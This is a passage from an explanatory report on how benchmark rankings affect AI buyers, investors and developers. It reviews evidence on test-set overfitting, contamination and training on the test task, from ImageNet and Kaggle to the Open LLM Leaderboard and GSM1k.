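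There is also evidence that customers don't simply choose the model with the top score. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that demand for one of Anthropic's Claude models held up after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark and Claude 60.4%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and found that customers who wanted role-play or translation mostly chose models that scored well below the top. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark results, yet they consistently accounted for less than 30% of usage. Something besides price and scores must have kept customers with the closed models.

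These results are compatible with the fifteenfold difference because that figure compares models at the same price. In practice, the most capable models usually cost more, and many tasks do not need them. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by editing one short piece of text. Its data does not include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly.

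### Investors

Share prices react to new models, but a release tells investors more than benchmark scores. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the three trading days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI returned about 1.1 percentage points more than the least exposed, after an adjustment for the overall market. Around 36 releases by other developers, the difference was about 0.3 points. Investors seem to distinguish major releases from minor ones, but they could be relying on the developer's name rather than benchmark results.

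The timing of the market's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model suggests that investors were responding to more than benchmark scores. The Chinese company released R1 on 20 January 2025, but according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated. Market commentators attributed part of the reaction to DeepSeek's claims of low training costs. The reaction to the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was almost immediate, and shares in the rival developer Zhipu AI fell 35% within the period studied. Other important news arrived during both episodes, so neither gives a clean estimate of how much a benchmark score matters to investors.

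### Private trials and usage data

The feedback loop would be weaker if serious buyers ignored rankings and tested models on their own work. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the most cited evidence on large companies. It reports that companies increasingly use public rankings as a first filter but still rely on their own tests and on feedback from staff. "We definitely look at the external benchmarks," one executive said, but added that buyers still had to try the models themselves.

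Andreessen Horowitz had a financial interest in part of this finding. The article's example of a public ranking is LM Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Thirteen days before the article appeared, Midha (2025) announced in *Investing in LMArena* that the firm was a founding investor in the company behind the ranking. The article's passage on benchmarks does not mention the stake. The stake is a reason for caution about the claim that companies increasingly consult such rankings. The finding that companies do not rely on them alone is more credible, because it does less to promote the investment.

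Much of what large buyers care about does not appear on a leaderboard. In the firm's next survey, 65% of companies said they preferred products from established suppliers where these existed, citing trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). This time the article disclosed that the firm had invested in OpenAI and that the respondents were not a random sample.

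*More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed people who build and use AI models and found similar results. Interviewees considered benchmarks useful as an initial indicator, but one said he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark. Some did say that a poor result could end a model's development, so a score can change what developers build even if it never decides a sale.

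Rankings can also matter a great deal when a buyer uses them only to choose which models to try. Suppose a company has time to try three models out of thirty and picks the three that rank highest. The fourth-ranked model cannot win the contract, however well it would have done in the trial. Its developer would gain a lot by moving up one place, while the second-place developer would gain nothing from this buyer by reaching first.

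Memorising test questions may get a model into a buyer's trial but will not help it there, whereas real ability helps at both stages. Good trials therefore weaken developers' incentive to raise the score alone, although a high score still helps a model get into the trial.

Buyers who use a model at work may still not notice when a higher score brings them little. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed programmers who moved to newer models with better results on a coding benchmark. They did not merge more finished changes into their projects each week, nor did programmers in five other upgrades that they had chosen for themselves. One likely reason is that the older models could already do the work people gave them, since the tasks did not become harder after the upgrades. However, a count of finished changes can miss improvements in quality.

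Buyers who follow usage rankings are relying on another public score that developers can work to raise, even though it records what customers chose. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by usage, which Demirer and colleagues call influential, and gives apps a 1% discount for letting it count their traffic. It also works with developers to offer discounts on their models. A developer could therefore climb the usage ranking by making its model cheap or free for a while.

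## ImageNet and Kaggle, where rankings held up under heavy targeting

Researchers competed for years on the image benchmark ImageNet and in competitions on the website Kaggle, yet when others tested the models on unseen data, those with clearly higher scores were nearly always still better. These are the best-studied counterexamples to Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, which implies that a benchmark stops being a good measure once developers work to raise its score. The benchmarks did have drawbacks, mostly in what researchers neglected while competing on them.

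### How ImageNet came to direct computer vision

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. A model has to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, some as similar as two breeds of spaniel. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries in ImageNet's annual competition by a wide margin. Neural networks are models built from layers of simple connected units, and training networks with many layers is called deep learning.

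In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), three leading figures in deep learning later named AlexNet as the catalyst for the change, and in 2013 researchers founded a conference devoted to the subject. If Wilson is right, ImageNet was performative, because publishing the scores changed what people worked on.

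Computer vision researchers then worked hard to raise ImageNet accuracy. Beating the best previous score became the main way to justify a new method. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase from Hardt, call this the "iron rule" of machine learning. Researchers often tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. Researchers also commonly adjusted their models' settings on the test images, which is how test-set overfitting arises.

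### Rebuilding the test sets

If researchers had overfitted the test images, their models should do worse on new images of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the original procedures for collecting the images as closely as they could. For ImageNet they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr, using only images that people had uploaded at around the same time as the originals.
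2. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency.
3. They mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to learn how often workers selected those.
4. For each class they drew ten new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies to the originals. They removed mislabelled images by hand and ended up with a test set of 10,000.

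Researchers built a new CIFAR-10 test set of 2,000 images, with two of them taking the role of the original student labellers. They then ran models from about a decade of research on both the old and new images.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed, as these ImageNet results show:

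| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet lost first place, but it had led NASNet by less than half a point.

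A straight line describes the ImageNet results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. A model that scored ten points higher than another on the old images therefore scored about 11 points higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a ten-point lead grew to about 17 points. Overfitting should have shrunk these leads, because later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images and should have lost more of their advantage on new ones.

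Chance cannot explain the drop either, since it would rarely move accuracy on 10,000 images by more than a percentage point. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reusing the test images had inflated every model's score by the same amount. In that case, the ranking and the progress over time would still be real.

### Why accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, using images that workers had selected more often. Compared with the original ImageNet, models scored about 2 points higher on the most often selected images and about 12 points lower on the main replica. Although all the images were correctly labelled, this 14-point difference was about as large as the range of scores among nearly all the networks that followed AlexNet.

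They also sketched a simple mathematical model of how every score can fall while the order stays the same. Each image has a difficulty τ and each AI model j has a skill sⱼ. The AI model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(sⱼ − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy of model j is:

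Φ((sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Harder images raise μ, which lowers every model's accuracy without changing the models' ranking. If σ² = 1, two models with skills of 1.5 and 1 score 85.6% and 76.0% when μ is 0, and 76.0% and 63.8% when μ is 0.5. The gap widens from under 10 points to about 12, although neither model has changed. So harder images alone could explain why leads grew on the new test set.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason the new images were harder. The votes of about ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often people in general would select an image. Flickr candidates were mostly of lower quality than ImageNet's images, which had already passed one round of selection, so a high selection frequency was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image. This is regressional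 Goodhart, but it affected the people checking the benchmark rather than those competing on it.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with coins. Someone who wants to match a pile of rigged coins that always land heads might flip fair coins ten times each and keep those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. It will have the same record as a rigged coin, but will still land heads only half the time in later flips.

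Forty workers looked at each image. On average, they selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the replicas 80.7% of the time, although the first study had put the replicas slightly ahead. After correction for the bias, only an estimated 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The slope of the line also fell to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09.

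The correction undermines the finding that gains were larger on the new images, but gains on the original images still carried over at roughly one for one. Overfitting, differences between the images and further noise in the workers' votes may each account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. Even if overfitting accounts for all 3.6, that is small compared with the 26 points separating AlexNet from the best model in the study.

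### Overfitting in Kaggle competitions

Rebuilding a test set always leaves some doubt about whether the new items are equally hard. Kaggle, where teams compete to make the best predictions from datasets posted by companies and other organisations, usually avoids this problem by splitting the test set at random into two parts. It posts scores on the public part throughout the competition but reveals scores on the private part, which decide the winner, only at the end. Because the split is random, a large systematic fall from public to private score suggests overfitting.

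*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of them, public and private accuracy rose together along nearly the same line. In the other, the organisers had not properly randomised the data split.

The researchers examined the top 10% of submissions separately, because teams had tuned those most and overfitting should be worst there. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, one of which received more than 35,000, public and private accuracy differed by at most about one point. Five of the 34 competitions had unusually large average gaps. One was the competition with the faulty split, and the other four had very little test data. Of those four, one had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from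 seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

They did find some signs of mild overfitting. Large gaps appeared more often than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with test sets of hundreds of thousands of examples, even a trivial gap is statistically detectable. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied a related problem, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a model's settings and keeps those that score best. It found no harm from excessive tuning in about 60% of runs, so the problem was still fairly common. Ordinary competition may limit the damage because, as *The Ladder* (2015) suggests, people often use the test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best.

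The meta-analysis did not study changes in rank, because closely matched teams can swap places by luck. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2021) has data on these changes from 57 Kaggle competitions. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.99, but the eventual winner had led the public leaderboard in only 29 competitions and had been in the top three in 45. One winner had been 54th. A leaderboard can therefore reliably separate strong entries from weak ones but often put the wrong entry first, which matters to a buyer who tries only the top few models.

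### Whether a leaderboard makes people work harder

In theory, a public leaderboard could also raise or lower the total effort contestants make. A contestant who sees a rival far ahead may give up, while one who sees a close race may keep working.

Lemus and Marshall built a mathematical model of how contestants decide whether to submit again or quit. They fitted it to the same 57 competitions, whose prizes ranged from $1,000 to $500,000, and simulated each competition with and without a leaderboard. On average, the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the top score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger contestants. But in about a fifth of the competitions, the leaderboard lowered the top score.

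They also ran an experiment that did not depend on the model's assumptions. They placed 220 students at the University of Illinois in 44 identical ten-day contests, with five students and a $50 gift card in each. The half randomly assigned a leaderboard received about 39 submissions per contest on average, compared with about 8 in the others, and had higher top scores. The effect was far larger than in the simulations, perhaps because the contests were small and the task was simple.

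This is good evidence that publishing scores can bring in new effort. It does not show where the effort came from, since the students may have spent less time on their courses. Lemus and Marshall also estimated that in most of the Kaggle competitions, the contestants' combined effort cost them more than the prize was worth. Constant feedback is also not necessarily the best way to get people to work. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2026), a theoretical analysis, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo find that a designer who wants the most total effort should withhold feedback at first and announce successes only later.

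### Whether ImageNet gains helped with practical tasks

New photographs of the same 1,000 classes cannot show whether a better ImageNet model is better at anything else. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks. They trained each model further on the data for each task and tuned its settings extensively. Among the models above 70% on ImageNet, each extra ten points of ImageNet accuracy went with the following gains, on a scale from 0 to 100:

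| Task | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, newer designs brought little or no progress after VGG, a network from the early years of deep learning. The satellite result is weaker evidence because most models already scored above 99%, leaving almost no room to improve.

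The eye-disease task did have room for improvement. Fang and colleagues got better results with data augmentation, which means training on copies of the images with changed colours and angles. With augmentation, larger images and extra training data, the older ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on the competition's scale. The larger ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, scored 0.890, and the winning Kaggle entry scored 0.936. Most of the available progress therefore came from changes other than using a model design that does better on ImageNet.

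*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes an experiment by Hardt's group that at first seems to conflict with this. The group built a dataset called ImageNot to match ImageNet in size and number of classes but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. It chose the images by their captions from a noisy web crawl, with no human checking. Well-known vision models still ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

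The likely explanation is that ImageNot's images also came from the web. Fang and colleagues note that earlier work had found strong transfer from ImageNet to 12 other datasets, all collected from the web. Their own tasks used images from clinics, microscopes, satellites and field cameras. ImageNet rankings seem to hold for photographs that people post online but are a much weaker guide for other kinds of images.

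When Fang and colleagues included the early, weaker models, ImageNet accuracy and practical performance rose together on most tasks. The first years of competition on ImageNet probably produced broadly useful advances, while later work brought real but narrower gains. Fang and colleagues recommend looking directly for methods that help with practical images, because some may not raise ImageNet scores, but they do not conclude that researchers over-optimised for ImageNet.

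### A narrower range of methods

The same pressure may have narrowed the field's methods. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use interviews and computational analyses to argue that benchmarking helped turn AI research into a monoculture of ever-larger deep learning models. They credit this approach with great achievements but say it has held back work on long-standing problems, such as explaining models' decisions and reducing their energy use.

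Eriksson and colleagues summarise the argument that benchmarks mostly reward one quality, such as accuracy, which deep learning can reliably improve with more data and computing power. On this account, researchers who need a record score to publish in a leading venue are safest making small improvements to a proven method. Koch and Peterson partly blame this for the rapid decline after about 2014 in research on several other approaches. These included Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on one another, and boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one.

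It is hard to say how much of the decline benchmarks caused. Some of these methods may have faded because deep learning worked better, which other ways of testing models might also have shown. Boosting also remained in use where it did well. The 2019 meta-analysis of Kaggle competitions suggested that many entries made similar errors because they relied on standard software, including the boosting program XGBoost. ImageNet had also helped deep learning break through when it was unpopular. But a benchmark can later make it harder for the next outsider method to do the same, if that method needs years of work before it can compete on accuracy.

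*Position* (2026) argues that the field should judge research by its ideas instead of small leaderboard gains. It cites evidence that the winning method often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. This evidence is compatible with the ImageNet results, where large differences between models held up and very small ones sometimes did not.

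### Why rankings may outlast scores, and why language models are harder to rank

Hardt concludes in his essay that machine learning benchmarks mainly provide rankings. A model's 83% accuracy on ImageNet does not reliably predict its accuracy on any other set of images, even one built by the same procedure. But a model that clearly beats another on ImageNet will usually beat it on similar datasets too. To choose which design to develop further, researchers only need to know which is better. This would explain how benchmarks could drive progress even though researchers broke the statistical rule that test data should be kept out of model development.

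Hardt thinks language models weaken this defence. ImageNet competitors generally trained on the same images, whereas language models train on huge and often undisclosed collections of text. A model may therefore rank higher because it trained on the test task. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

Language models can also attempt almost any task, so their benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task is a voter, and every voting system has flaws. For example, a benchmark might add up each model's rank on five tasks, with the lowest total winning. If model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, A wins with a total of 7 to B's 8. Suppose a weak model C is then added, and it comes last on the three tasks where A is best but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's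 total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B wins, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks of this kind, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more diverse.

His third concern is that models are becoming better than the people who evaluate them. Evaluators can use other models as judges, but those judges tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct such biases using a small number of human judgements. But when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, Hardt writes, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

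## The Open LLM Leaderboard and training for the test

The AI company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely downloadable large language models (LLMs), from 2023 to 2025. Hardt's concern that a model can rank higher because it trained on the test task proved justified there. Some high scorers later did worse on new questions of the same kind. Training on the test task affected scores more than leaked questions did. Once researchers gave every model the same preparation, newer models lost nearly all of their lead over older ones on two of the leaderboard's main tests.

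### From launch to retirement

In 2023 a Hugging Face team tried to reproduce the published scores of several models and found it nearly impossible. Developers published scores without the code that produced them, and often used the prompts and settings that most favored their own model. So the team tested every model on the same questions in the same order. Its tests included MMLU (the college-level multiple-choice benchmark), ARC (school-level questions), HellaSwag (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). By June 2024, more than 2 million people had visited the leaderboard in ten months and Hugging Face had evaluated about 7,500 models, according to the company's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

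Members of the public could submit models. In the company's post, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues list "earning public recognition" among people's reasons for submitting them. Submitters did not have to build a model from scratch. It is much cheaper to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, or to merge several models by combining their parameters. Some people submitted many versions at once, which invites test-set overfitting. Several models at the top of the ranking had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Hugging Face noticed that a high rank did not always bring a model many users.

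In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests. Models had reached human-level scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, so those tests no longer separated the best models well. Some newer models also showed signs of training on test questions or very similar material, especially for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which some fine-tuning datasets included. MMLU's answer key also contained errors, and GSM8K's scoring program stopped reading at a colon, so some wordy models scored zero.

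The replacements were harder:

- MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with ten answer options instead of four
- GPQA, science questions at PhD level, to which its creators restrict access
- MuSR, long computer-generated puzzles such as murder mysteries
- the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition mathematics
- BBH, 23 tasks on which language models had originally done worse than people
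- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as using a certain word

Hugging Face also tried to direct attention away from models built only to rank well. It added a hand-picked list of recommended models and let users vote on which submissions it should test first.

Several well-known models ranked about the same under the new tests, but some that had scored high on GSM8K scored almost zero on the MATH problems. That looks like overfitting to GSM8K, although the MATH problems are also much harder and require a strict answer format.

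In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its scoring program had rejected correct answers on the MATH benchmark because of how models wrote them. It rescored 3,751 models. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The models themselves had not changed, so comparing their downloads before and after the correction could show how much a published rank affects adoption.

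The leaderboard closed a month later. In a post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended leaderboards run by other groups, with Chatbot Arena first. burtenshaw gave little explanation beyond saying that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. One commenter, who said he had built the top model of its size and type, complained that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their work with everyone else's. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, the final count was over 11,000 models.

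### A fresh copy of GSM8K

Hugging Face suspected contamination but could not prove it from the scores. Outsiders can rarely check for it directly, because only the developers have the training data. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2025) documents that most developers publish no figures on how much of that data overlaps with the tests. Outsiders can instead write new questions and see whether scores fall, as researchers had done for ImageNet.

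Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. OpenAI had published the benchmark in 2021 with about 8,500 problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, and they called their new test GSM1k. They built it as follows:

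1. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems and asked for new ones that needed the same number of steps. They banned the use of language models, whose output might have echoed the original.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers threw out any problem where the two answers differed, which cut 2,108 problems to 1,419.
3. A quality check left 1,375. The writers had tended to choose slightly larger numbers than GSM8K uses, so the researchers removed more problems until the sizes of the answers matched. This left 1,205.

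They then checked that the new problems were no harder. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so could not have been trained on it, did about equally well on both. These checks matter because hidden differences in difficulty had complicated the ImageNet replication.

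The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 percentage points. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k. They describe this as evidence of Goodhart's law.

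So the effect of competition was less uniform than on ImageNet, where every model lost accuracy and the order barely changed. On GSM8K, a model that lost no accuracy on the new problems could be better at arithmetic than one with a slightly higher score. But even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

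The strongest models did not show the drop, perhaps because their developers filtered out test questions more carefully, or perhaps because a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination.

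Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it saw in training. Models that assigned the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models showed minimal drops, even though their developers reported that the training data included a few GSM8K questions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination was probably not the whole explanation. Developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release.

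These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The best models were already scoring above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so it is no longer useful for comparing leading models.

### Practising without seeing the questions

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that applies knowledge of the test during training, including collecting data similar to the test. For instance, Qwen 1.5's developers mixed questions and instructions into the web text on which they first trained the model, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of data and chose between them partly by benchmark results, which can favour test-like data even if nobody sets out to include any.

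Developers break no rule by training language models on questions. They have good reason to do it, because the models first learn to predict the next word of a text and people want them to answer questions. Contamination is different because a model that has seen the test's answers can score well without being able to do the task.

Training on the test task makes comparisons unfair when some developers do more of it than others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban such training, and it became common. The wins in Mexico City were legitimate, but they were a poorer guide to who would win at sea level.

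Checks for contamination cannot rule out training for the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check, in which developers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from GSM8K, to find copies and close paraphrases. A training set could pass this check and still consist entirely of arithmetic word problems like those in GSM8K. It is also unclear where contamination ends. Research on *soft contamination* examines whether reworded test questions in training data help a model with other questions on the test as well as the duplicated ones.

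### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models enough training for the test that earlier differences in such training should no longer matter, and then tested them. They did not try to find out what each model had already been trained on.

The researchers used 56 base models, which have finished their main training but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices that amount to training on the test task. Moving the cutoff two months either way gave similar results.

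Newer models had often used more computing power, so a fair comparison has to allow for it. The researchers estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times the amount of text it trained on. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy and C is its compute. The score from guessing is r, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. Models do no better than guessing until log C passes cₑ, and then accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average difference in accuracy between newer and older models with the same compute.

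Newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before the GSM8K test. Older models improved greatly, many of them from chance-level scores to well above chance, while newer ones gained little. The gap shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

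The researchers next tried to reproduce the newer models' lead using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each on the practice material, and the copies gained a similar lead over the originals, 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When both groups received the full practice, the difference vanished again. So the procedure can cancel an advantage known to come from practice.

Another experiment shows that leaked questions do not explain the MMLU lead. Questions in ARC and HellaSwag have four possible answers, but the usual scoring method does not show them to the model. It compares the probabilities the model gives each answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the highest. Scored this way, newer models had no clear lead on either test. When the researchers showed the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.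 A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both formats. Removing the lettered options from MMLU also cut the newer models' lead to less than a point. The newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily know more.

Hugging Face had chosen its 2024 tests partly to avoid contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the correction to five of them, reusing the same practice material:

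| Test | Lead of newer models (points) | Gap after equal preparation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Only the remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. They could reflect real progress, or the practice material may have suited those tests less well. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap after preparation fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The results on GPQA and MuSR are more telling, because newer models' lead on them still came from practice even though Hugging Face considered both tests free of contamination, GPQA because access to it was restricted and MuSR because it was new.

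The correction changed rankings as well as averages. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 for the same compute, and Pythia, an older family from the research group EleutherAI, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the scores of all three rose with compute along nearly the same line. In the MMLU ranking, models moved an average of 4.8 places, and one moved 16.

These results do not mean that the field had stopped progressing. Newer models often used more compute, and the comparison is designed to remove that advantage. Comparing models at equal compute also misses some gains. Llama 3 8B used about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B and performs about as well, but it has roughly a ninth of the parameters and so costs much less to run.

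The team also found the pattern in 36 chatbots and similar models, where newer versions scored 6 points higher on MMLU and 15 points higher on GSM8K than older ones before the correction. They suggest that developers' aims changed. In early and mid-2023, developers tuned chat models to give answers that people preferred, and Meta's report on Llama 2 included no benchmark results for its chat versions. By 2024, developers were openly tuning such models to raise benchmark scores. This is direct evidence that effort moved toward what the rankings measured, though it does not show how much of the change the Open LLM Leaderboard caused.

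### Whether rankings then agree

If unequal practice distorts rankings, different benchmarks should produce more similar rankings when every model gets the same practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by fine-tuning each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without preparation, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked about 76 of every 100 model pairs in the same order. With preparation, it was 0.76, or about 88 pairs in 100. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

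Fine-tuning could have created the agreement by making the models more alike, so the researchers also ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted ordinary new text. This ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The order therefore seems to reflect something the models already had, which increases with the compute used to train them.

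The result is most useful to someone who plans to adapt a model to their own task, because it indicates which model will be best after adaptation. A customer who will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs now. The method also has practical limits. Many benchmarks no longer supply training data, some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and the study covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

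### When practice builds a useful skill

A developer could reply that a model trained on arithmetic problems has learned arithmetic, which is what users wanted. Training older and newer models on the same 600,000 practice problems does not refute this, because the practice may have taught the older models arithmetic that the newer ones already knew. In that case, the newer models really were better at arithmetic before the extra training, though anyone with the right data could close the gap. Someone who wanted to solve arithmetic problems without fine-tuning a model would still have been right to choose a newer one.

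Researchers can distinguish a useful skill from familiarity with a test by keeping the content and changing the format. On MMLU, newer models lost their lead when the lettered options were removed, so their advantage was in answering multiple-choice questions, which few users need help with. The evidence for GSM8K is more favourable. Newer models led older ones by 19 points on the original test, while the largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points. The two studies used different sets of models, but memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of that lead. Models had become better at this kind of problem. Researchers would have to test them on other uses of arithmetic, such as checking an invoice, to find out whether they had become better at it generally.

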